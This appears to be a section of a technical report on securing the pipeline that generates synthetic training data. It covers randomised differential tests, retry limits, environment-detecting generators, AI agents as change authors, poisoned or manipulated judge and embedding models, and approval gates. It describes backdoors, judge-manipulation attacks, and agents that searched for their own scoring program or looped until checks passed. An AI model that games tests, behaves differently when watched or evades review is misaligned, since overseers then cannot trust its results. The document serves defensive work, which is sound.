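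### Submitting the change before drawing the inputs

The order of the steps matters as much as the permissions. A safe procedure goes as follows:

1. The employee submits the manifest with all its components. The submission service keeps its own copies, and she can no longer edit them. A correction counts as a new submission.
2. The harness fetches every component by hash and recomputes the hashes. It takes the baseline from the developer's record of approved generators, so she has no say in the comparison version.
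3. The harness draws the test inputs from the inputs of the production job, with random numbers that did not exist when she submitted the manifest.
4. The harness enters the run in a log before generating anything. Then it runs both generators on the same inputs and compares the records.
5. The harness signs the result, whether pass or fail, and adds it to a store in which nobody can edit or delete entries.

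SLSA mentions signed test results as one kind of evidence about a revision but leaves their format to each source control system. The result should contain at least the manifest hashes of both generators, the harness's version, a hash of the list of inputs, the thresholds and the outcome. An entry for the employee's edit might look like this, with invented hashes: proposed generator c46d…, current generator 71ae…, harness 19b2…, 3,000 inputs with list hash e803…, first run, pass. Anyone who later doubts the result can check whether those inputs were a fair selection.

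Drawing the inputs after submission prevents the change author from fitting the change to the test. If the template distorts one answer in a thousand, a random draw of 3,000 inputs includes at least one affected answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If she had known the inputs in advance, she could have written a template that works correctly on all of them, and the chance of including an affected answer would be zero. The protection is weaker for rarer faults. If 250 records in a million are bad, the draw includes at least one only 53% of the time.

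A bad answer can be in the sample and still go unnoticed, because one strange record among 3,000 hardly changes an average. The harness should therefore also show a reviewer the individual pairs that differ most. For sensitive subjects, it can draw extra inputs. If 1% of the questions are medical, a plain random draw of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, which is too few to detect anything but a large change. A rule in the harness could require at least 500 medical questions.

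An employee who can add easy questions to the input pool could double its size and so halve the share of difficult ones. To prevent this, the harness should draw from a version of the pool fixed and hashed before she submitted her change. If her change adds new seed documents, the harness also has to draw some inputs from those, because the old pool contains none of them.

The change author must not be able to influence the random numbers either. If the harness computed them from the manifest's hash alone, she could add invisible spaces to the template, recompute the hash each time, and submit the variant that yields the easiest inputs. Using a number that the harness generates after the submission prevents this.

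An honest author whose change fails the test will want to see the records that caused the failure. Showing them is reasonable, but those inputs can't be reused to retest the change, because she may correct the template for those cases only. Drawing new inputs for each run solves this, but over many attempts she could still learn which measures the harness uses and how to stay just inside the thresholds.

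### Repeating the test until it passes

Two runs of the same test can give different results, because the inputs differ and the model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a bad change has a 10% chance of passing one run. If the employee can run the test five times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance rises to 65% with ten runs and 88% with twenty.

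She might do this in good faith. Programmers often restart a failed check because they think the test is at fault, and sometimes they are right. Attackers also benefit from being able to retry without penalty. In the TanStack case, the attacker repeatedly replaced the proposed change within ten minutes, and each replacement started a new run. According to Security Boulevard, these were probably trials to see whether writing to the cache had worked.

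The developer can count only one run, tighten the threshold so that several tries together are no riskier than one, or pool several runs into a single result. To compare these rules, suppose that a good change passes one run 95% of the time, that the measurement error follows a bell curve, and that errors in different runs are independent. The chances of approval are then:

| Rule | Bad change passes | Good change passes |
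|---|---|---|
| Up to five tries, best result counts | 41% | over 99.9% |
| One counted run | 10% | 95% |
| Up to five tries, stricter threshold | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Five runs pooled into one result | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Counting only one run is the simplest rule, but it rejects one good change in twenty. People whose changes are rejected will ask for another run, and if the developer routinely agrees, authors can again rerun the test until their changes pass.

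For the stricter threshold, the developer has to cut a bad change's chance of passing each run from 10% to about 2.1%, so that its chance of passing at least one of five runs is 10% (1 − 0.979⁵). A good change then passes a single run only 81% of the time, but it has five tries. This works only if the limit of five holds, because with ten tries the bad change's chance of passing rises to 19%.

Pooling works best because averaging five runs cancels much of the random error. But the harness must always complete all five. If it stops as soon as the running average passes, a bad change gets through about 12% of the time instead of 0.2%. That is still far better than 41%, because earlier failing runs still count toward the average.

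A single run with 15,000 inputs has much the same effect as five pooled runs of 3,000, and nobody can choose when to stop. Running both generators on 15,000 inputs, at 500 tokens a record, takes 15 million tokens, or 3% of what the production job will generate, plus whatever the judge uses. For a version that will not change again, one large counted run is probably the best rule.

Revised versions need a different rule. If the employee fails, rewrites her sentence and submits again, the two runs should not be pooled, because the earlier one measured a different generator. Instead, the threshold should become stricter with each attempt. The harness has to count attempts by the purpose of the change and by the person or team behind it, not by the manifest's hash, which changes if someone adds a single space. The reviewer should see every failed attempt. A determined author could still evade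 the count by describing the same change differently or asking a colleague to submit it.

The test also needs a rule for crashes. The generator's code has access to the records it produces, so the change author could make it crash when they look bad, leaving no result. The attempt would still appear in the log, because the log entry comes before the run. The harness can treat every crash as a failure unless someone other than the author confirms that a machine broke down.

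These rules don't help against an error that is the same in every run. If the comparison doesn't measure the property that a bad change damages, the change passes every time, and pooling only makes the false result look more certain.

### Generators that behave differently in the test

Even a fair test on the submitted version can mislead if the generator can detect that it is being tested. The malicious Trivy program that Aqua Security describes checked an environment variable to detect whether it was running on GitHub's automation service. If it was not, it treated the machine as a developer's own and installed a second program that kept running in the background. A test on GitHub's service would not have shown that behaviour, even though the file and its hash were the same in both places.

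A data generator could use similar signals. Its orchestration code might read the host name and choose the clean prompt on any machine whose name contains "test". A backdoored model might respond to the date, which some chat templates insert into the prompt, and start writing altered records a week after approval. The generator could also respond to the style of its inputs if the test uses tidy questions that a team wrote while production uses messy ones from real users. In each case the manifest hash matches because no component has changed.

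The same mismatch can happen by accident. If the serving software switches to a faster, less precise mode for large batches, the test's small batches will never trigger it.

One remedy is to make the test environment identical to production, with the same container image, processor type, launch options, batch size and job queue, and neutral machine names. Drawing the test inputs from production removes the difference in style. A program that counts records can still behave well for the first 10,000 and then change. To prevent this, the developer can divide production into jobs of the same size as the test. At 3,000 records each, the million records become 334 jobs. Each job starts from a clean state, so a counter never gets past 3,000.

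The developer can also remove the signals by running the generator without a network connection, with a clock fixed to a date from the manifest, and with only the environment variables that the manifest lists. If the records need the real date, the developer can declare it as an input and test several dates, including later ones. Removing every signal is hard, because a program can estimate how busy a machine is from the speed of its own work, or read a processor's serial number. An author who knows the system well may think of a signal that the test environment's builders missed.

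The harness should compare the first few thousand production records with the records that the same generator wrote in the test. The gate in front of training can hold back the dataset until the comparison is complete. The two sets should agree on every measure of the differential test, within random error. If they don't, either the generator behaves differently in production or the production inputs differ from the test inputs. To tell which, the harness can insert some of the original test inputs among the production inputs and compare only the outputs for those inputs across the two runs.

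A generator whose output changes only halfway through the run would pass a check on early output. Comparing a random sample from the whole run would catch the change, but only after the run is complete. Either check can miss behavior that has a very rare trigger, as can the test itself.

### AI agents as change authors

The change author may well be an AI agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production. Anthropic considers it conservative, and its leaders have estimated 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. These are the company's own numbers, and they cover its code in general, not data generators specifically. More broadly, the share of GitHub projects with active coding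 agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a separate Anthropic report on the use of its coding tool.

An agent can defeat a weak test without bad intentions. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a program that trains a small AI model run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The average speedup grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the employee asks an agent to get her template through the differential test, the agent could use the same loop and would settle on whatever wording passes. Limits on attempts matter more when the author is an agent, because an agent can submit a hundred variants overnight, while a person might give up after three failures. The harness should count the employee and all the agents she directs as one author. Otherwise, she could get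 around the limit by starting more agents.

In 2026 some agents under evaluation searched for the program that scored them, so a developer should not trust an agent to stay away from the harness. The agent should have its own account with no write access to the harness, its inputs or its results. If it uses the employee's login instead, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted, and the agent gains all her permissions.

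SLSA defines a "trusted person", who may approve changes, as a human. An agent can therefore propose a change to the generator, but its approval never counts towards the two that SLSA requires at its highest source level. If the agent uploads the change itself, two people have to review it. If an employee uploads the agent's work under her own name, she counts as one of the two, even if she has barely read it. Meeting the requirement shows that two people took responsibility for the change, but not that either of them understood it.

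The volume of changes makes careful reading less likely. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The reviewer is therefore a useful extra check, but those bugs were apparently honest mistakes, and the analysis doesn't measure how often it would catch a change designed to get past it.

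An AI reviewer could qualify as a trusted robot if nobody acting alone could alter its weights, prompt or permissions. But if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the change, separate accounts and permissions would not make the two independent, because they may share blind spots or even a backdoor. The same worry applies to the comparison harness, since a model that writes most of a company's code has probably written much of the harness too. However, the harness is small and should change far less often than the generators it tests, so people can read every line of it even when they cannot read every proposed change.

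## Checking the judge and embedding models that do the comparing

People can check a small harness by reading every line, but they can't check a judge or embedding model by reading its weights. These two models determine which differences between the old and new records show up in the result. If both fail to detect the damage that a change does, the proposed generator can pass even when the inputs are drawn fairly and the comparison program reports its results accurately.

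### From two sets of records to a verdict

For each seed input, the judge compares a record from the current generator with one from the proposed generator, using a rubric of written criteria, and picks the better one. Some judges favour answers in a particular position, so the harness shows the judge each pair in both orders. It then computes how often the proposed generator wins. Two equally good generators should each win about half the time, so the harness might accept any win rate between 45% and 55%. In another design, the judge scores each record on its own and the harness compares the averages.

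Averaging can hide damage even if the judge is right every time. Suppose the employee's new sentence ruins 1% of the answers and leaves the rest as good as before. The ruined answers win none of their comparisons instead of half, so the overall share of wins falls from 50% to 49.5%. With 3,000 pairs, chance alone can move that share by about 1.8 points in either direction.

A judge prompted to compare only quality may rate the two records as equal even if the new generator recommends a different painkiller in equally fluent prose. The harness can also prompt the judge to check whether the records differ in anything besides length, and count how often the judge reports a difference.

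An embedding model turns each record into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way. The distance is 1 minus this value. The harness averages the distance between the current and proposed records for the same inputs, then subtracts the average distance between two runs of the current generator. If the result is near zero, the change moved the records about as far as random sampling does. Rare damage can disappear here as well. If 1% of the records change their meaning but each moves by only 0.02, the average rises by 0.0002.

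### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Embedding models capture the topic of a text better than its details. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a notice about grants. Two sentences, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one raises the similarity to 0.98, so the model places the contradictory pair closer together than the pair that agrees. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test of negation.

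Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This tests search rather than direct comparison of the answers, which can have different vectors even if the correct one isn't closer to the question. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an embedding model to detect that a template has changed "5 mg" to "50 mg".

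Judges have other weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judges and security. One study lists twelve possible biases, including a preference for longer answers. A judge with this bias could reject the employee's harmless sentence, which is supposed to shorten answers, or approve a harmful template that pads them. Another study built a benchmark to provoke biases, and even powerful judges made errors on more than half of it.

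A developer can measure ordinary weaknesses like these because they affect everyone's changes similarly. Tampering is harder to measure because the attacker chooses where the model fails and tries to leave its other results unchanged. An ordinary weakness and tampering can look the same in a single test result, and a change author who knows about a weakness can exploit it without access to the judge or embedding model.

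### Records that influence the judge

The employee can't edit the judge, but her template shapes the text it reads. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of access in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, where the attacker can change only the answer under evaluation, not the judge's weights or instructions. Their testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 judges.

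On translation tasks, five open models were tested as judges. When the judge scored each answer on its own, attacks succeeded 60% to 72% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When it chose between two answers, they succeeded 4% to 35% of the time. This favours pairwise comparison, but the gap is partly due to how success was defined. With single scores, an attack succeeded if the score rose even slightly more than the measured quality of the answer. In pairwise tests, it succeeded only if the judge rejected a reference answer. Each figure is also based on only 30 translation examples.

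The judge with the 4% average was Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five. The most effective attack still succeeded against it 28% of the time. Al Masoud and colleagues report that standard attacks failed against Alibaba's commercial judging service, but combining two methods raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6. All these judges are older than the models a developer would probably use in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those models.

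Filters that look for unnatural text are an unreliable defence. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack called JudgeDeceiver; three detection methods missed 40% to 100% of the answers it manipulated. Li, Xu and colleagues had more success with splitting the text into unusual tokens before the judge reads it, and with using a separate language model as a detector. However, the splitting makes the judge less accurate on unmanipulated text, and the detector requires extra computation.

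A data generator makes this attack easier to spot in one respect, because the harness compares finished records and whatever influences the judge must therefore be in the training text. A person who reads a few records would probably notice an instruction addressed to a judge, but might miss a stock phrase that happens to raise scores.

### Tampering with the judge itself

An attacker who can alter the judge's training can manipulate the judge without putting a suspicious instruction in the records. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Mistral model on about 100,000 examples to rate answers from 1 to 5. They planted a marker (a rare nonsense word, a writing style or a sentence structure) in some of the examples. They also trained a second model to include the marker in every answer, and had the judge rate that model's answers to 80 questions.

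They tested three levels of access to the judge's training data. With minimal access, the attacker can edit the texts but not their scores, like someone who plants text on websites that the judge's developer later collects. With partial access, the attacker can also change the scores, as a dishonest annotator could, but can't choose which examples the developer uses. With full access, the attacker can choose the examples too, which corresponds to supplying the finished weights. The results below are for the nonsense word, with 10% of the training data poisoned. In the pairwise test, the attacker's model competed against Google's Gemma-9b-it.

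| Access | Average score out of 5, before and after | Share of answers with the top score, before and after | Share of pairs won, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1% | 19% → 31% |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% | 28% → 25% |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 94% | 23% → 95% |

With full access, poisoning 1% of the training data, or about 1,000 examples, raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6. The pairwise judge was hard to corrupt with less than full access. Full access matters most here because an employee who fine-tunes the judge or uploads its weights has it, although Tong and colleagues describe it as the least practical setting.

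Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal the tampering. On unmarked answers, the fully poisoned scoring judge's scores matched GPT-4o-mini's 45% of the time, slightly more than the 42.5% before poisoning. In the pairwise test, agreement fell from 79% to 54%, which a routine check should catch. The researchers also poisoned a safety filter, which then passed 83% of marked unsafe prompts, up from 45%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%.

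The differential test could also expose a crude attack. The employee's edit is supposed to change little besides length, so a generator that suddenly wins 95% of its comparisons is suspicious. The harness should stop for an unexplained improvement as well as for a loss. A more careful attacker would make the judge's preference just strong enough to cancel the damage, bringing the generator's win rate back to about 50%.

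As a defence, Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which averages the weights of two fine-tuned judges. Merging a scoring judge with a pairwise judge cut the share of top scores from 94% to 0% in the full-access test, even though both judges were poisoned. They attribute the drop to dilution, which would be more convincing if one of the judges had been clean. In the minimal-access test, merging lowered the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 55% to 35%. The two judges must also share a base model, and merging probably wouldn't remove a backdoor already in it. Further training on clean data reduced the share of top scores from 94% to 6%, but a developer who suspects poisoning may not know which data is clean.

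An attacker may be able to make a judge less accurate without changing its weights. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the rubric. They used an automated search to find rubrics that preserved the judge's accuracy on a benchmark but reduced it on a different set of questions, by up to 9.5% for judgements of helpfulness and 27.9% for judgements of harmlessness. Al Masoud and colleagues note that independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals, so a reviewer might well approve one.

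This can also happen without a dishonest editor. The model was rewriting the rubrics to improve them and was not told that some of its feedback was reversed. An honest colleague who revises a rubric to fit mislabelled examples could do the same. The judge's manifest therefore has to include its rubric, and a good benchmark score isn't enough to approve a new rubric.

### Tampering with the embedding model

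The research on backdoored embedding models covers search and classification, not comparing two sets of training data. In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to give any text containing a marker a vector they had chosen. This worked for 97.7% of marked texts and barely affected the others. The backdoor also survived later fine-tuning for other tasks.

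*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the embedding model of a system that looks up example code for a language model to use. The altered embedding model worked normally on most requests. On requests containing a chosen word, it ranked insecure code among the top five results 51% of the time, although that code made up less than 0.05% of the collection. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code in over 40% of the targeted cases.

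Neither attack, as it stands, would hide a change in a differential test. If every marked record gets the same vector and only the proposed generator writes marked records, those records move away from the old ones and the measured distance grows. To hide the damage, an attacker would have to make the embedding model place each altered record near the harmless answer to the same question. Neither paper tested this, but both show that an attacker can control where the model places marked text while it still passes ordinary tests, so a developer should not assume that this harder attack is impossible.

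### What pinning the hash preserves

The harness should load the judge by hash, like its other tools, and the hash should cover the prompt, rubric and settings as well as the weights. This pinning is needed to stop anyone from swapping the judge between tests, and it makes results from different months comparable. But if the judge already had a backdoor when the hash was first computed, the harness will load the backdoored judge every time and the hash will still match. An embedding model that overlooks changed numbers will pass the hash check in the same way.

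Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a machine can run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both behaviours to any new compiler it builds. The attacker can then restore the original source code. The backdoor survives every rebuild, and nobody can find it by reading the source.

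A judge is like Thompson's compiler in that checking everything around it doesn't help if the judge itself is corrupt. The similarity is closer if a developer uses the current judge to choose training data for the next one, because a hidden preference might pass between them, as it did in some of Kim and Choi's experiments. Unlike the compiler, though, a judge doesn't reproduce itself, so training its successor without its help stops the preference from being passed on. The compiler also has clean source code that specifies what it should do, whereas a judge's weights have no readable original to check them against.

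The computer scientist David A. Wheeler found a way to use that source code. His method, diverse double-compiling, which he set out fully in a 2009 dissertation, works as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave as the source code describes, though its bytes will usually differ from the suspect compiler's.
2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
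3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, which must have been built from the same source by a copy of itself. If compilation is repeatable, the two should match bit for bit.

A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. A second judge of separate origin is useful too, because an attacker then has to corrupt both. But the exact comparison doesn't work for judges, because two judges disagree about many pairs even when neither has been tampered with. A disagreement is therefore a reason to read the records, not proof of tampering. Retraining the judge from its original data wouldn't provide proof either way. Training often gives slightly different weights each time, and if the data was poisoned, the new judge will have the backdoor too.

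*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) establishes a theoretical limit on what testing can achieve. It describes a classifier with a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

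This applies to judges insofar as no realistic number of test questions can rule out a secret trigger. But a developer who has the judge's weights can also inspect them. The paper proves that some backdoors stay hidden even then, but only for certain simple kinds of network, not for large language models. A developer who has the hash of a clean original can still detect a swap.

Practical searches for triggers have mixed results. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested four methods on language models with planted backdoors. Three used the models' gradients to construct a trigger, but they never found the right one. They produced strings that made the models misbehave in a general way. The fourth ranked candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behaviour, and it found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But it can only find triggers that are on its list of candidates, and a writing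 style would be hard to list.

### Testing the comparison with planted differences

A developer can measure how often the judge misses known differences. Someone other than the change author takes pairs of ordinary records and damages one record in each pair, for example by changing a dose, deleting a warning, reversing a recommendation or inventing a source. The harness mixes these pairs with real ones and counts how many of the damaged pairs the judge flags.

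If the judge misses a share m of such changes, its chance of catching all n independent changes is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the judge catches 59 out of 59, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of changes like these. If it misses one, the developer needs 93 planted changes to make the same claim. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 changes with no misses.

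A judge that flags every pair would also catch all 59 altered pairs. To measure false alarms, the check needs unaltered pairs as well, taken from two runs of the current generator.

The bound applies only to changes like those the developer planted, in roughly the same mixture. If five of the 59 planted changes were altered doses and the judge caught all five, the developer can say only that it misses fewer than 45% of altered doses (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). A developer particularly worried about doses should plant 59 altered doses. The result also applies only to the version of the judge and the rubric used in the check, so the developer must repeat the check if either changes.

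The check reveals almost nothing about whether the judge has a secret trigger. If a judge ignores damage only when a record contains a certain rare word, and none of the planted records contains that word, the judge can catch all 59 and still approve the attacker's generator. Planting more changes doesn't help unless one of them happens to include the trigger.

Embedding models need a different version of the check, because the harness uses them to compare whole sets. Each trial is a complete comparison in which some share of the new records is damaged. Generating fresh records for 59 trials of 3,000 would take about 88 million tokens, or 18% of what the production job in the example generates. The developer can instead store one set and insert damaged records into copies of it, which requires generating far fewer tokens. The developer can also vary the share of damaged records to find the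 smallest share that the comparison reliably detects. The embedding model may miss altered numbers even when a large share of the records is wrong, in which case the harness needs another way to check numbers.

### Judges with a shared origin

Adding a second judge helps only if it fails on different records from the first. Suppose each judge misses 10% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same change only 1% of the time. But if half of each judge's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss about 5.3% of harmful changes, and even ten such judges would all miss the same 5%.

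Judges fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share weaknesses because they use the same tokenizer and learned from the same raw text. If the base model has a backdoor, every judge built on it may have the same one. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning doesn't always remove backdoors from embedding models. Different names, prompts or suppliers don't make such judges independent. The judge shouldn't share a base model with the generator either.

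A different base model doesn't guarantee independence either. Al Masoud and colleagues report that text optimised to deceive Llama-3-8B also deceived GPT-4 in 79% of cases. In another study they cite, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models, and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The best protection the study found was a committee of seven models with different architectures, which cut the success rate to as little as 10% to 19%. The study tested manipulated text and prompts, but not judges with backdoors.

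Judges can also share a fault because they follow the same instructions. Ding and colleagues wrote their biased rubrics for one model, Qwen3-14B, but the rubrics also misled judges from the Gemma and DeepSeek families. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Judges with different origins therefore need rubrics that different people have written and tested separately.

The rule for combining verdicts also affects how many judges an attacker has to corrupt. With a majority vote among three judges, the attacker has to corrupt two. If any single judge can block a change, the attacker has to corrupt all three, but good changes are blocked more often. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good changes and the errors are independent, 14% of good changes are blocked. A sensible compromise is to have a person read the disputed records whenever one judge objects.

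### Other ways to check the verdict

Some comparisons use no learned model, so they can't inherit a backdoor from one. These and the other remedies have different gaps:

| Remedy | Can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judges of separate origin | Tampering with one judge, or a weakness of one model family | Weaknesses that the families share |
| Exact comparison of records | Any change, if generation is repeatable | Little use when an edit should alter most records |
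| Counts of words and numbers | Marker words, altered doses, missing warnings | Different meanings in the same words |
| String-kernel test | Broad shifts in wording | Rare or very small changes |
| People reading random records | Wrong advice, odd phrasing, text aimed at the judge | Rare records and hidden traits |
| Separate change control | Later swaps of or edits to the judge | Faults present from the start |

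Exact comparison works best for changes that should have no effect, such as a library update. If the generator can repeat its output exactly, one altered character is enough to stop the approval. Exact comparison is little help for the employee's edit, which should make nearly every answer shorter.

Word counts can still detect her edit. The harness counts each word in both sets, adjusts for length and lists the words whose frequency changed most. A nonsense word like the one in the *BadJudge* experiments would top the list if it appeared in every new record and in none of the old ones. The threshold for flagging a word has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the records contain 50,000 different words, a 5% false-alarm rate per word would flag about 2,500 by chance. Dividing 5% by 50,000 gives a threshold of one in a million for each word. A similar program can extract every number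 with its unit, which makes up for the embedding model's weakness with doses.

A string-kernel test is a statistical test that measures how many short sequences of characters two sets of texts share, which can help establish whether they come from the same model. It can detect broad changes in phrasing without being given specific words to look for, but it can miss an added "not", which changes only a few sequences. Counting methods can also miss hidden traits like the one in the dolphin experiment.

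Human readers are slower than a judge model, but a marker that the attacker trained into the judge has no effect on them. A pair of 500-token records contains about 750 words and takes three minutes to read, so 200 pairs take about ten hours. If 1% of the new records are bad, a sample of 200 pairs has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but if only 250 in a million are bad, the chance is 5%. Somebody with medical training should read the medical answers.

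The harness should choose these pairs at random. If it shows people only the pairs that the judge or the embedding model ranks as most different, a tampered model can hide the bad records. The people reviewing the pairs should also record their own opinions before they see the judge's verdict, since they might otherwise defer to it.

### Changing the judge

The judge needs a manifest and an approval process separate from the generator's. The manifest lists the same kinds of components as any other model's, plus the rubric and the code that turns the judge's reply into a score. For example, if that code treats an unreadable reply as a draw, a template that causes unreadable replies will push the result towards 50%. People who propose changes to the generator should not be able to approve changes to the judge, and people who train the judge should not approve their own work.

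Before using a new judge, the developer can run both the new and old judges on stored pairs of records, including some with planted differences, and have people read the pairs on which the judges disagree. If the new judge is a fine-tuned version of the old one, agreement between them is weak evidence that the new judge is reliable. The new judge should not be used for the first time in the test of an important generator change, because nobody could then tell whether an unusual result came from the generator or the judge.

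A signed test result should include the hashes of the judge and the embedding model. If the judge later turns out to be faulty, the developer can use its hash to list every generator whose approval relied on that judge. The developer can then withdraw those approvals and repeat the tests with a different judge, starting with the generators whose data is about to go into training.

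## Enforcing the approved hash at generation and at training

After a new generator passes a valid test, two people have to approve it before it goes into production. Automatic gates then have to block every unapproved version, both when a generation job starts and when training reads the data.

### What the two people approve

The employee describes her change as "one added sentence asking for shorter answers". That description may be accurate but omit another change in the same submission, such as a new retry rule. The approvers therefore sign a statement that contains the manifest hash (c46d… in the earlier example), the hash of the signed test result and the name of the dataset that the generator may write. Before signing, they review a list of differences between the new manifest and the one in use. Her edit should change only the prompt template line, so if a second line differs, they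 ask her about it.

Similarly, Source Level 4, the highest source-code level in SLSA version 1.2, requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch before it takes effect. The uploader can be one of them, so the employee needs only one colleague's approval. Since the controls have to work even if she is the attacker, that colleague is the only independent check. For a change that will shape a million records, the developer could reasonably require two reviewers besides the author.

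As with test results, an approval covers only the final revision. The hash enforces this automatically, because a corrected template has a different one.

An approval also holds for only one context, which the hash does not identify. A generator approved for customer-service questions has the same manifest hash when somebody uses it to write medical answers. So the approval has to name the dataset, and the gate has to compare that name with the job's request.

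SLSA also requires the system to show reviewers clearly what they are accepting, with readable diffs for all plain text. Reviewers can't read a diff of a 140 GB weight file and can see only that the hash has changed and where the new file came from, so they depend much more on the test.

A review rule can fail completely if nothing enforces it. This happened in May 2025, when, by xAI's account, someone got around its review process and changed Grok's prompt. According to VentureBeat, xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public can comment on each change. Bloomberg Law reports that xAI also promised additional checks on employees who modify the prompt. Publishing the prompts helps only if the chatbot runs the published version, because otherwise somebody could bypass the review again and leave the public file unchanged.

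### The gate in front of generation

A generation gate ties the approved version to the running job. In the example it works as follows:

1. The employee requests a job. Her request contains a manifest hash, a range of seed inputs and the name of the dataset.
2. The gate looks up the approval for that hash and dataset, verifies both signatures and checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
3. It verifies the test harness's signature on the test result and confirms that the result is a pass for the same manifest.
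4. It copies every component into storage that only the gate can write to, recomputes the hashes there and compares them with the manifest.
5. It compares the launch options with the manifest and stops if the request contains an option that the manifest doesn't list.
6. If everything matches, it starts the job with a temporary credential for submitting records. Otherwise the job does not start, and the gate logs the expected and actual values.

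SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* is equally strict about launch options, recommending that verification fail on any parameter it doesn't recognise. It adds that the interface may be too low-level if it is hard to say which parameter values are acceptable. A job that accepts any list of commands is almost impossible to check, since the commands differ every time. Checking is easy if the job accepts only a manifest hash, a dataset and a range of inputs, because every other setting is in a hashed file. If the gate also starts the job with an empty environment, nobody can lower the filter's quality threshold through an environment variable.

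The credential in the last step matters because the employee can also run the generator on other machines, for example to try out a new prompt. Without the credential, she can't get receipts for the records she generates there, and the training gate rejects any record without a receipt.

### A receipt for each batch

The previous sections divided the million records into 334 jobs of up to 3,000 records each. Each job produces one batch and one receipt. The receipt for the seventeenth batch might look like this, with invented values:

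| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch | 17 of 334 |
| Dataset | Customer-service instructions, version 8 |
| Generator manifest | c46d… |
| Approval | 5d20… |
| Seed inputs | 48,001 to 51,000 |
| Records before filtering | 3,000, root hash 2b7f… |
| Records after filtering | 2,790, root hash e5a4… |
| Rejected records | 130 for length, 80 for low quality |
| Signed by | Receipt service, 14:32 on 6 October 2026 |

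A receipt service separate from the generator must sign the receipts, because the generator's orchestration code may come from the change author. The service takes the manifest hash from the credential that the gate issued, so a job cannot substitute another generator's hash. It collects the records once from the serving software and again after the filters.

With only the second hash, an investigator could not tell whether the filters had removed 210 records or 1,000. The receipt service can use both hashes to check that every kept record is identical to one of the original 3,000. This check works only if the filters don't edit records, so any text cleanup should happen before the first hash. An investigator can also run the approved filters on the stored originals and see whether the same 2,790 records remain. Storing the originals is practical because a million records of 500 tokens take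 up only about 2 GB.

A receipt can still be misleading if the orchestration code sends the receipt service some text that the model never wrote. Recomputing some of the records can detect this.

### The gate in front of training

The training gate runs just before the training job reads its data:

1. The training team submits a list of batches, which two people have approved in the same way as a manifest.
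2. For each batch, the gate verifies the receipt's signature and checks that the generator's approval is still valid and covers this dataset.
3. It copies the data into read-only storage, recomputes the hash of the filtered records and compares it with the receipt.
4. It checks that all 334 batches are there and that none appears twice.
5. It starts the training job with access to that storage and to no other source of data.

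This gate stops records added after generation. The employee has write access to the ordinary storage, so she could append 250 records to batch 17, but the batch would no longer match its hash. If she put them in a new file, that file would have no receipt. The fourth step is meant to catch her if she leaves every record intact but lists one batch ten times, which would give its contents ten times the influence on the model.

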